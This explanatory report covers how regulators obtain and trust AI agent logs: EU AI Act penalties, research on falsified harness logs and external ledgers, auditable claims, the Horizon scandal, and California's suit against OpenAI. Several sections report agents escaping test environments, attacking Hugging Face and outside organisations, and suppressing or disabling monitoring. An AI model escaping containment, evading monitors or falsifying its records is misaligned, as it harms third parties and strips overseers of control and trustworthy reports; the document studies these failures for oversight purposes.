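For the systems the AI Office supervises, however, the European Parliament and Council extended the middle level of fines to breaches of any applicable provision of the Act, "including those not listed in Article 99(4)". The AI Office can also impose daily payments until a company obeys a binding request.

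| Situation | Legal basis | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| A provider refuses a national authority, and the Article 16 argument succeeds | Article 16 with Article 99 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| The same refusal, and the argument fails | Penalties under national law | Varies by country |
| A provider hands over incomplete logs | Article 99 | €7.5 million or 1% |
| A deployer refuses a national authority | Article 26 with Article 99 | €15 million or 3% |
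| A provider disobeys a binding request from the AI Office | Digital Omnibus | €15 million or 3%, plus up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day |

For a provider with a worldwide turnover of €2 billion, the maximum fine is €60 million at the middle level and €20 million at the lowest. The daily payments could reach about €274,000. For companies that have only just outgrown the definition of a small business, the Omnibus set the maximum at these two levels to the lower of the two figures. The middle-level maximum for such a company with a turnover of €100 million therefore fell from €15 million to €3 million.

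The wording for the AI Office suggests that lawmakers knew in 2026 that the list in Article 99 was incomplete. They added an item to it, on duties that companies along the supply chain owe one another, but still left out Article 21. A provider's lawyer would use this to argue that the omission was deliberate. The better reading is probably that national authorities can punish a refusal, but the first provider to contest the size of the fine will have a respectable argument.

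Besides imposing fines, authorities can evaluate a system under Article 79. Companies must cooperate with the evaluation, and if the authority finds from evidence other than the logs that the system breaks the rules, it can order the system's withdrawal. The risk of losing the European market gives a provider a stronger reason to share its logs than a disputed fine does.

### An applicant rejected in January who complains in September

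Suppose a 55-year-old woman applies for a job in an EU country on 10 January 2029. The employer uses a hiring tool that first went on sale in 2028, so the logging duties apply. The tool gives her a low score and the employer rejects her the same day. Over the summer she learns that several older acquaintances had the same experience with that employer, and on 10 September she complains to the market surveillance authority.

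The provider and the employer could both have deleted the log of her application on or after 10 July. Unless the authority can show that six months was too short for a hiring tool, neither company has broken the Act's retention rules, and the authority can hardly treat the missing entry as a sign of guilt.

Even if both companies delete logs as soon as they are allowed to, the authority can still use those from about 10 March onwards. The provider must also keep its technical documentation until 2038.

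| Question | Evidence available in September | Can the authority answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Did the employer tell her that it was using a high-risk system? | Her emails and the employer's standard letters | Probably |
| Does the tool keep the logs that the Act requires? | Logs since March, technical documentation | Yes |
| Did the provider follow the Act's rules when it designed and tested the tool? | Technical documentation, quality management files, any surviving data sets | Largely |
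| Does the tool give older applicants lower scores now? | Logs since March, new tests | Yes, if someone can supply the applicants' ages |
| What score did she receive in January? | None, unless a company kept the log for longer | No |
| Did a recruiter look at her application first? | Staff emails and testimony | Only with luck |

The authority could run her application through the tool again. If the provider has saved the January version and the employer can reconstruct its settings, the test would come close to repeating the original run. If the test uses a newer version, it would show only how that version handles her application.

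So the authority may be able to prove that the tool breaks the Act and order the provider to correct it, which would help later applicants. It may also be able to fine the employer if the employer never told her about the tool. But it probably can't prove what happened to her application, which is what she complained about and would need to show in a claim for compensation.

Complaining earlier would help, but perhaps not enough. Suppose she complains on 10 May about a tool that the provider built on its own general-purpose model. The national authority can't act against that provider, so it refers the matter to the AI Office on 20 May. The AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act, so it may not answer until 20 September, ten weeks after the log may lawfully be deleted. It can order the provider to retain its data before opening a formal investigation, but in a case like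 this it would have to do so almost at once.

The AI Office can impose a fine until five years after a breach ends, which is far longer than providers must keep their logs. If the breach was a single event on 10 January 2029, the AI Office could fine the provider until January 2034, but the provider would not need to keep the log after July 2029.

### General-purpose models have few required logs but clear penalties

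The logging duties in Article 12 apply to high-risk systems, not to general-purpose models as such. Providers of general-purpose models must draw up documentation, and providers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce the risks those models pose. The Commission can ask for far more information than providers must document.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 91 of the EU AI Act has allowed the European Commission to request the documentation a provider must keep and "any additional information" necessary to assess whether the provider complies. That could include logs of an agent's behaviour, if the company has kept them. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request and set a deadline. A panel of independent scientists can also prompt the Commission to make a request.

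If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do it. The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate risks on a European scale, in particular after a warning from the scientific panel. The Commission may request access to the model, including its source code, through a software interface or other technical means. The AI Office must consult a board of national representatives before it evaluates a model, but Article 92 doesn't repeat the strict conditions that a national authority must meet before it sees the source code of a hiring tool.

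Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine. During talks with the AI Office, the provider of a high-impact model can offer commitments. The Commission may then make them binding and close the matter.

Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Failing to comply with a request for documents or information is itself grounds for a fine, so a provider can be fined for refusing to hand over logs. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, which is rarely difficult when the provider has declined to answer a written request.

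The Act requires high-risk systems to create logs, but the fine for a provider that withholds them from a national authority is uncertain. For general-purpose models, the fine for withholding logs is clear, but the company may never have created the log that the Commission wants.

### The first requests

The Commission used these powers within weeks. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the news site Euractiv that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* does not name the recipients. More than thirty companies received requests, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas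 del AI Act* (2026), published on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web. Some requests dealt with the safety of the most advanced models. Others dealt with copyright and transparency, and went especially to companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks or had not published summaries of their training data.

Mätzler reports that the documents were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Omnibus's rules for AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request. Article 91, which covers general-purpose models, makes no such distinction and obliges the provider to supply the information. The wording of the Act would therefore count against a company that ignored such a letter and argued that the title made a reply voluntary.

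The requests followed a summer in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. On 11 September, a journalist asked the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, about OpenAI's agents, and he said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), citing the news agency AFP, quotes him as adding that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore". This was a fair description of the rules for general-purpose models, but the logging duties for high-risk systems would not apply for almost fifteen months.

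In October Virkkunen linked the AI Office's requests to security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Their requests concerned an OpenAI agent that had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model that had gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already disclosed documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and used its formal power to ask for more.

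Bot Mutiny notes that legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company is still using for research, development or prototyping and has not yet put on the market. If an agent misbehaves during an internal test of an unreleased model, the provider could therefore argue that the Commission has no right to the logs. The argument is weaker if the model was already on the market when the test took place, because the provider then has a duty to assess and reduce the model's risks, and the Commission could ask for the test logs to check whether it did.

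## Can a log prove that an AI system broke a rule?

A log can prove that an AI system broke a rule if the relevant entry is genuine and contains the facts the rule depends on. Proving that the system never broke the rule is harder, because someone must also show that no entry is missing. This difference will matter if OpenAI and Anthropic give the AI Office the logs of the agents that broke into other organisations' computers, because the companies' own software presumably wrote those logs.

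### What a hash chain protects

Engineers can make later changes to a log detectable with a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, while changing a single comma gives a different one. In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's hash from the entry's text and the hash of the entry before it:

hash of entry n = H(text of entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

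Here H is the function that calculates the hash. Suppose an agent sends three emails, and shorten the hashes to three characters:

| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00, email to Ann | 000 | 7c1 |
| 2 | 10:05, email to a newspaper | 7c1 | e09 |
| 3 | 10:09, email to Ben | e09 | 4b2 |

If somebody later changes "a newspaper" to "Carol", the hash of entry 2 changes from e09 to, say, a55. Entry 3 still contains e09, so anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch. Deleting entry 2 leaves a mismatch too.

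A person who controls the whole log can get round this by recalculating every later hash as well. To guard against that, the company can regularly send its latest hash to an outside party as a checkpoint. If the outsider holds 4b2 and the company later produces a chain with a different third hash, somebody has rewritten the log.

A digital signature also proves who vouched for the entries. The software signs them with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Outsiders can't forge it, but the company can sign a false version of its own log.

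These methods protect a log's integrity but can't show that the log is complete, because they cover only the entries that the software wrote. If the software never writes the entry about the newspaper, it will calculate Ben's entry from Ann's, and the chain of two entries, the signature and the checkpoint will all be valid. They will also be valid if an entry was false from the start.

### An experiment with false logs

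Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* on agents that write computer code. Such an agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software that passes the model's requests to tools and returns the results. The harness also writes the log.

The researchers added a hash chain to the log of the harness aider and made the harness falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model had never produced. The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs, so checking it revealed none of the falsifications.

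Dai and colleagues also kept a ledger outside the harness. One program copied everything that passed between the harness and the model, and the ledger also listed every process that started and every file that changed. They caught all 28 by comparing the ledger with the log. Anything missing from the log was an omission, and any log entry that didn't match the ledger was an invention or an alteration.

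That was an easy test, since the researchers knew what they had falsified. In a harder one, they fixed every rule of the comparison before collecting 84 new logs, and then altered copies of 66 of them. The comparison found 64 of the alterations and wrongly flagged none of the 84 originals. In an earlier test, it found 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered logs under the exemptions the researchers had named in advance. They reduced the 37 to one partly by adding exemptions after reading the logs.

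The ledger also exposed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends several at once, SWE-agent rejects them and logs neither the model's reply nor the rejection. This fault, or a similar one, left gaps in 19 of SWE-agent's 28 logs in the harder test. The gaps were unintentional, and the logs looked complete.

A careful reader is no substitute for a second record. Dai and colleagues made one careful change to each of 115 logs and asked AI models and human volunteers to say which logs somebody had altered:

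| Reader | Altered logs flagged | Unaltered logs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| Humans (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Newer models might be better at spotting clumsy changes to a log, but an omission may leave no trace. When the researchers asked whether aider's logs were faithful, Claude called 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply unfaithful, and also 5 of the 13 faithful logs. DeepSeek flagged faithful logs more often than incomplete ones.

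In all sixteen agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined, only the harness wrote the log. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. A regulator that obtained one of these logs would therefore need an independent record of the same events, made by a party or system that the audited one doesn't control.

Even a ledger outside the harness can prove only that the model produced certain words, not that the words were true. In one test, the harness told the model that a failed software test had passed, and this false result entered the ledger with the rest of the conversation. The researchers detected it only because the ledger also contained the test program's exit code, which indicated failure. The agents in these experiments also worked on small programming tasks for at most seven minutes, whereas a company's agents may run for days and use many outside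 services.

A ledger's independence depends on who controls it, because a company that runs both the agent and the ledger could falsify both. Dai and colleagues addressed this by retrieving the model provider's copies of 708 calls to the model, all of which matched the ledger exactly. This check would work for an employer that uses another company's model only if the provider had kept its copies. OpenAI is its own provider, so the AI Office would need other evidence about the intrusion into Hugging Face, and could start with Hugging Face's server logs.

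### What makes a claim about an agent checkable

An auditor also has to know what the records should prove. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, call a claim auditable if four things are settled before the audit reaches a verdict:

- the policy, including its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records needed, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them
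- the rule for reaching a verdict

A log can't settle the claim "our agent is safe" unless someone first specifies which records would count for or against it. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logging but doesn't name the records that would settle a particular claim.

Zhao and colleagues allow three verdicts on a claim that every action complied with a policy. The claim is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every action and each action complied. It is contradicted if the records establish that at least one genuine action broke the policy. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. Nian and colleagues had already shown that a missing field can make a single action undecidable, and Zhao and colleagues extend this to claims about many actions.

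Zhao and colleagues describe a hypothetical firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". This doesn't specify a period, policy or record, so the researchers narrow it to the claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of a policy called P-7. Under P-7, a person must approve the recipient and the exact attachment before the agent sends the email. One approval may cover several documents for the same recipient.

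Three systems run by different teams write the records. The agent keeps its own log. An authorisation server records each approval as a "grant", a permission that specifies the recipient and the attachment's hash. A mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, logs each delivery and recalculates the attachment's hash.

| Email | Agent's log | Authorisation server's log | Mail gateway's log | Finding |
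|---|---|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | Sent under a named grant | A person approved this recipient and attachment | Delivered, with the same recipient and attachment | Complied |
| tx-23 | Sent after a confirmation in the chat window | Complete, with no matching grant | Delivered to an outside address | Broke the policy |
| tx-31 | Sent, with no grant named | Lost for that hour | Can't show whether anyone approved it | Undecidable |
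| An extra email | No entry | No matching grant | Delivered from the agent's account | Undecidable |

The email in tx-23 broke policy P-7, which requires a grant from the server. The agent's log makes the email look approved because it contains a confirmation under the account of a user called Alvarez, but the agent's own interface wrote that confirmation. Alvarez may still have wanted the agent to send the email, and none of the three logs can show what Alvarez understood or intended.

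For tx-31, the firm lost the server's log while moving data to new storage. Somebody may have approved the email during that hour, so Zhao and colleagues would consider it an error to find a violation. The auditor should report the lost log as a separate record-keeping fault.

A hash chain cannot show whether an agent sent an email that is missing from its log. An agent's log can be signed and have a valid chain, yet contain only three emails when the gateway delivered four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, or a person may have used the account.

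### Why one exception is enough

The single email tx-23 contradicts the firm's claim, even if the agent sent 500 such emails in March and the records for the other 499 are perfect. If tx-23 had never existed, the auditor would still have to match all 499 deliveries to valid grants and be satisfied that no email could leave without passing the gateway before accepting the claim.

Zhao and colleagues prove this by comparing two possible histories. In one, the agent sends emails a and b, and a person has approved both. In the other, it also sends email c, which nobody approved, and leaves c out of its log. The agent's log is identical in both histories, so an auditor who reads only that log has to give the same verdict in each. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the verdict has to be "undecidable". An auditor who also reads the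 gateway's log can tell the histories apart, because that log contains c in the second.

Proving even a single breach can require a complete log. The auditor could not say that nobody approved tx-23 if the server's log had gaps for the relevant period. A rule such as "never email a newspaper" would be easier to enforce, since the delivery alone would prove the breach.

The proof assumes that the audited company may leave actions out of its log but never invents any. The falsified logs in Dai and colleagues' experiment show that software can invent entries. The assumption is still reasonable for entries that count against the company, because a company rarely has a reason to make up its own breaches. A company's log is therefore better evidence against the company than in its defence. Entries that make someone else look responsible, such as a record that an employee's account clicked "confirm",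 deserve more suspicion.

Auditors may struggle to match records even when all of them exist. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that checked customers' identities for a consumer credit product. The agents logged their use of tools, but an internal audit found that nobody could trace those entries to the customers' cases. Even accurate entries could therefore have been useless to a customer who wanted to know why the company had turned them down. Zhao and colleagues recommend giving every action an identifier that appears in all the logs.

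When a missing record makes it impossible to tell whether an AI system broke a rule, the uncertainty puts the regulator at a disadvantage if it has to prove a breach, or the company if it has to prove that it complied. Zhao and colleagues leave open who should have the burden of proof, which is a question for the law.

### Could a human have intervened?

Some rules depend on facts that even a complete log of actions usually leaves out. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, considers a bare log, which records that an action happened, when, and whether the system permitted it. Such a log can't show whether a human could have intervened, because that depends on whether somebody had the authority to stop the action and enough time to do so.

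In the email example, the server recorded the approval of tx-19 at 10:02:11 and the gateway delivered the email at 10:02:15, so anyone who wanted to stop the email had four seconds. The times don't show whether anyone was watching or had a working way to stop it.

Janssen argues that a record can show whether an AI system broke a rule only if it contains two kinds of information. The first is the legal category of what was involved, such as whether a file was protected data or a recipient was outside the company. The second is the relation on which the answer depends, such as whether a permission was still valid or whether one document came from another.

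Suppose one agent at a bank reads confidential papers about a merger, and a second agent sends a message to the bank's traders. The bank permits both actions. There was a breach only if information from the papers reached the message, and a log of the two actions doesn't show whether it did. The logs might also include the reasoning each model wrote before it acted, but that reasoning may not reflect what drove the action.

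Janssen's criterion is a proposal, and much of the argument for it follows from defining a bare log to exclude the necessary facts. Real logs may contain more. Janssen plans to test the criterion by giving three panels of experts the same cases with different records. One panel would get a bare log, another a log that also shows where information came from, and the third a log with both that information and the legal categories. If the experts with bare logs did as well as those with the fullest records, Janssen would accept that the criterion was false or trivial. The report contains no results from the test.

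A court can also look beyond the log to a staff rota, the system's design documents or an employee's testimony, which might show whether a human could have intervened. Janssen's argument rules out relying on the log alone. It doesn't cover patterns across many decisions, including discrimination, so it doesn't establish which records would prove the age claim against Workday.

### What investigators need after an incident

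After an incident, investigators must establish the cause as well as the breach, and their access to the system limits what they can find. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical financial firm whose AI agent steers clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be tampering with the model's training data or with a document the agent consults, a hidden instruction in the agent's input, a model update or a weak permission check.

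The company that built the model has its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data. In the example, it concludes with high confidence that corrupted training examples caused the agent's conduct. The financial firm has the logs, the instructions and the documents, but not the model's internals. It can show that the suspect document alone doesn't reproduce the behaviour, and that the permission checks ran as configured. An outside regulator starts with only the agent's outputs and whatever the firm chooses to share. It can show that the agent behaved harmfully but can't determine the cause by itself.

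The evidence also disappears at different speeds. The contents of processor memory may change within a single request. The model's full input text usually disappears after the request unless the firm logs it. Logs last longer, and training data and weights last longest, but the company that built the model normally keeps the data and weights private. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore advise investigators to collect the most short-lived evidence first. Much of this short-lived evidence will exist only if somebody set up the recording before the incident.

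Investigators also need to prove which version of the model acted. In the example, the regulator saves the agent's outputs and the version name, and later learns that the provider has updated the model. A test of the new version may reveal nothing about the old one, and even the original version can give different answers to the same input. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for a verifiable, timestamped link between an agent's behaviour and the exact model, settings and documents behind it. TRACE, the research tool that stores both the model name requested and the name the provider reports, would supply part of that link, but investigators would still have to trust the provider to report the name accurately.

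Nobody has yet evaluated the proposed procedure across real investigations. It also assumes that a regulator has limited access, which legal powers can change. If the European Commission uses its power to request access to a model, it can examine much more than the model's outputs, provided the version involved in the incident still exists.

### When courts trusted a faulty computer

The Post Office scandal in Britain shows the opposite danger, that a court may trust a record too much. Subpostmasters, who run local post office branches, used an accounting system called Horizon, which calculated how much money each branch should hold. If a branch held less, the subpostmaster appeared to have lost or stolen the difference. Faults in Horizon made it show shortfalls that did not exist.

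Courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on computer evidence between 1999 and 2015, according to the Law Gazette. The UK Government acknowledges in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) that hundreds of them were innocent. Others may still be waiting to clear their names. Computer Weekly reported in *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had separately prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters for benefits fraud, with the Post Office's support.

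A change in the rules of evidence made these prosecutions easier. A 1984 law required anyone relying on a computer record in an English criminal court to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. Parliament repealed that requirement on the advice of the Law Commission, which reviews the law in England and Wales. Since 2000, the courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. If a defendant can show that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution must prove that it wasn't. But a subpostmaster had little chance of finding a fault without access to the software.

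A hash chain would not have helped with these faults, because a chain is just as valid for a wrong balance as for a correct one. The subpostmasters didn't control Horizon, so its record of their branches was independent in that sense, but it was still wrong. The proofs by Zhao and colleagues assume that independent records are accurate. In a real case, somebody has to test that assumption, and the person the record incriminates needs a chance to challenge it.

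The government has argued that the presumption was not the main cause. It blamed deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, according to the news site DIGIT, and said that changing the presumption would not stop someone from misleading a court. That is a fair objection, but a prosecutor who has to show that a system is reliable must at least look for faults in it.

Reform has been slow. The government asked for evidence in January 2025 and stopped accepting responses that April. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, then proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have brought back the 1984 requirement, according to its text on the UK Parliament website. She later redrafted it, and by the time the House of Lords debated the new version on 10 March 2026, the government had offered to address the issue through the rules of criminal procedure instead. In Parallel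 Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), one speaker objects that this would leave in place "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable".

Baroness Kidron, another peer, asked in the same debate how anyone could contest a computer's evidence without proper access to the system that produced it. She also warned that AI makes the presumption less defensible, because AI systems can produce information that is plausible but false. The government's review expressly covered AI-generated evidence. While the presumption stands, a prosecutor who relies on an AI agent's log doesn't have to show that the agent's software recorded events correctly unless the defendant produces some evidence that it didn't.

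The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) described proposed rules on evidence from computers as a way to encourage compliance with "existing statutory conditions for admissibility", a more modest aim than abolishing the presumption.

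## What happens when the company holds the records and the regulator must ask?

The company that ran an AI system often holds the only copy of its logs, so the regulator has to ask for them. The company can answer slowly, answer in part or refuse. California is now testing what an oversight body can do in that situation. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, who can investigate companies and sue them on the public's behalf, demanded records from OpenAI about the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Bonta says he received very little, and he sued on 16 November.

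### What California alleges

OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). In a report of 26 August, it acknowledged that experimental models had bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet. California and OpenAI disagree about whether the company could have foreseen the attack, and about how honest it was with the public and the state.

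In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that hundreds of agents that should have stayed inside OpenAI's research environment attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. OpenAI claims it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. These are allegations, and the case was less than three weeks old in early December 2026.

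The complaint also covers other incidents. Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If both figures are right, the public knows only that the other 50 or more incidents happened.

OpenAI had sent notices about misbehaving models to 100 outside organisations by 30 September, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, written for an association of privacy professionals. This third figure is hard to reconcile with the other two because one incident can affect several organisations, while another can stay entirely within OpenAI. An outsider can't match the notices to the losses of control without the underlying records.

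Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. He alleges that the company answered with a little public material, blog posts that he calls "self-serving", and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms. He also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a longer statement in which the company points to a technical report, a separate independent report, notices to affected organisations and stronger safeguards. The company adds that the lawsuit seems to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found.

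Both accounts could be accurate, because a company can publish a lot about an incident and still keep the underlying logs to itself. Reports help a regulator understand what happened, but OpenAI or someone it commissioned chose what to put in them, and the state can't check that choice without the logs.

### A lawsuit that doesn't depend on a logging law

California is suing under two broad laws, neither of which requires a company to log what its agents do. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares, and Bonta says OpenAI's testing endangers those rights.

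Bonta instead compares OpenAI's conduct with its promises. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports his allegation that OpenAI never put in place the continuous monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework, the company's published safety policy. If the state can prove this, the policy becomes evidence that OpenAI misled its customers. Waldman and Edelman worried that policies protect the companies that write them, but this one gives the state something to enforce.

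Public documents were enough to start the case, but to win it the state will probably need to show what OpenAI's staff knew before July. The evidence for that is in alerts, test plans and internal messages. Bonta makes his allegations "based on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for claims they believe but haven't confirmed first-hand.

He is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. He also wants the company to return money it obtained improperly, surrender any profits from the practices, and pay up to $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

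The size of that penalty depends on what counts as one violation. The complaint describes about 17,600 separate actions by the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so the possible totals are far apart:

| If each of these counts as one violation | Number | Maximum for two defendants |
|---|---|---|
| An incident OpenAI has publicly disclosed | 27 | $135,000 |
| A loss of control OpenAI has admitted to the state | 80 | $400,000 |
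| An action by an agent in the Hugging Face attack | 17,600 | $88 million |

A judge might reject all three ways of counting violations, and the state could argue for another, such as counting each misleading statement to customers. Under any method, the state has to prove the number of violations, and OpenAI holds most of the records the state would need. The court orders probably matter more to OpenAI than a penalty at the lower end of the table, because they could change how it tests models.

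### A subpoena needs a judge behind it

An American attorney general can issue an investigative subpoena without a judge's approval, but can't use it to seize the files if the company's answer is inadequate. The state has to ask a court to order compliance, and the company can argue there that the demand is too broad or that the law protects the documents.

Another Californian regulator has shown how long this can take. The state's privacy agency began investigating a company in early 2024, after a consumer complained that the company had ignored requests to opt out of the use of personal information. About a year and a half later, on 6 August 2025, the agency was still asking a court to enforce its subpoena, according to the law firm Orrick's *California privacy agency asks California court to enforce subpoena* (2025). A company that deletes its logs after six months could by then have lost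 everything from the time of the complaint.

Bonta moved faster, suing OpenAI 47 days after serving the subpoena of 30 September. His suit covers the company's conduct as well as its failure to answer. It also gives him a second way to get the records, because during the stage of a lawsuit called discovery, each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. If OpenAI withholds something, the state can ask the judge to order its release, and the company risks punishment for contempt of court if it disobeys.

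Getting records through court discovery can also be slow. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train AI models. A dozen similar cases joined it before one judge in April 2025, and in September 2026 the parties asked him to decide the main questions without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) describes how he was still accepting briefs from outside groups in November. In the Workday case, the order that made Workday list the customers using its AI features came about four years after Derek Mobley's first complaint.

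The European Commission starts from a stronger position than California's attorney general. It can itself fine a provider of a general-purpose model that doesn't comply with a formal request, and the provider has to go to court to contest the fine. In California, the attorney general has to go to court first. The same legal arguments may come up in both places, but court delays hurt the provider in Europe and the attorney general in California.

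The threat of a lawsuit can still protect records before anyone hands them over. On 3 August, thirteen days after OpenAI announced the incident, fifteen state attorneys general told the company in a letter to preserve every record of it, including any notes the agent had left "for future versions of itself" (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). The letter gave the states no documents, but it would make a later deletion hard to explain as routine.

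A preservation letter covers only incidents that its sender knows about. The attorneys general wrote about the Hugging Face incident. When OpenAI later admitted dozens of other losses of control, the oldest records of those incidents may already have been deleted under its normal schedule, unless the company had decided to keep them.

### Asking for records without knowing what exists

The state needs some idea of what records the company has before it can dispute a refusal to hand them over. Bonta's staff had no list of OpenAI's test runs, the logs each run produced or when the company would delete those logs.

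Alabama responded by asking for nearly everything. Its attorney general, Steve Marshall, issued a subpoena in August with sixteen requests, six of them taken almost word for word from the fifteen states' letter, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) defined the incident partly by citing OpenAI's blog post about it, and added anything "relating to" the events described there. Without those words, OpenAI could have limited its answer to the events it had chosen to disclose.

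The company can object that a broad request is too burdensome, or send thousands of files in which the important ones are hard to find. A narrower request is harder to evade but requires more knowledge. A regulator can ask for "all documents about the July incident" without any technical understanding, but a useful request for an agent's log would have to name the kinds of detail that the research tool TRACE stores. A state lawyer who had never seen such a log might not think to ask for them.

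Gizmodo reported that Marshall also asked for details of every employee involved in training the model and the names of anyone who had raised concerns beforehand. OpenAI had until 14 September to comply. Employees can tell an investigator which logs exist, which are reliable and who read them at the time. But a list of people who raised concerns could expose them to retaliation if it reached the wrong person, and some employees may keep quiet if they expect to be listed.

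OpenAI has since dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators, Duball reports, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. One of them had been the company's contact with METR and Redwood Research, outside organisations that took part in reviews of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies. Even if that is true, the dismissals give other employees a reason to be careful about what they tell outsiders.

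The company may also be unaware of some events. According to the Associated Press's summary of Bonta's complaint, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A company could answer a subpoena completely and honestly and still omit such an incident. Dai and colleagues found the same weakness on a small scale, in agent logs that looked complete but had unplanned gaps.

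Hugging Face's server logs are valuable because OpenAI didn't write them and can't delete them. The 100 organisations that received notices from OpenAI may hold similar records, and a state could ask each of them which of its systems an agent had entered and when. If OpenAI's logs contained no matching entry, the state could ask the company to explain that specific omission. This comparison doesn't work for incidents that stayed inside OpenAI, such as the attack on its own infrastructure that Bonta also describes, because no outsider would have recorded them.

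### Trade secrets and legal privilege

Companies that refuse to hand over records usually argue that the records contain trade secrets, that a lawyer's involvement makes them confidential, or that the request is too broad.

The trade secret argument is often partly true. An agent's log can reveal how a company trains its models or what an unreleased model can do. A log of a cyberattack may also contain working methods that other attackers could copy, so OpenAI may have had good reasons for some of its redactions.

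Courts usually respond by limiting who sees the material instead of excusing the company from producing it. A judge can restrict access to named lawyers and experts, forbid them to use the material for anything else and keep it out of the public file. For especially sensitive records, the experts may have to work on an offline computer that the company provides, without taking copies. On 27 January 2025 a federal judge in California ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs in a copyright case a complete training dataset, according to the law firm Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025). Training data is among the things AI companies guard most closely, so a log of an agent's actions over one weekend should be easier to obtain.

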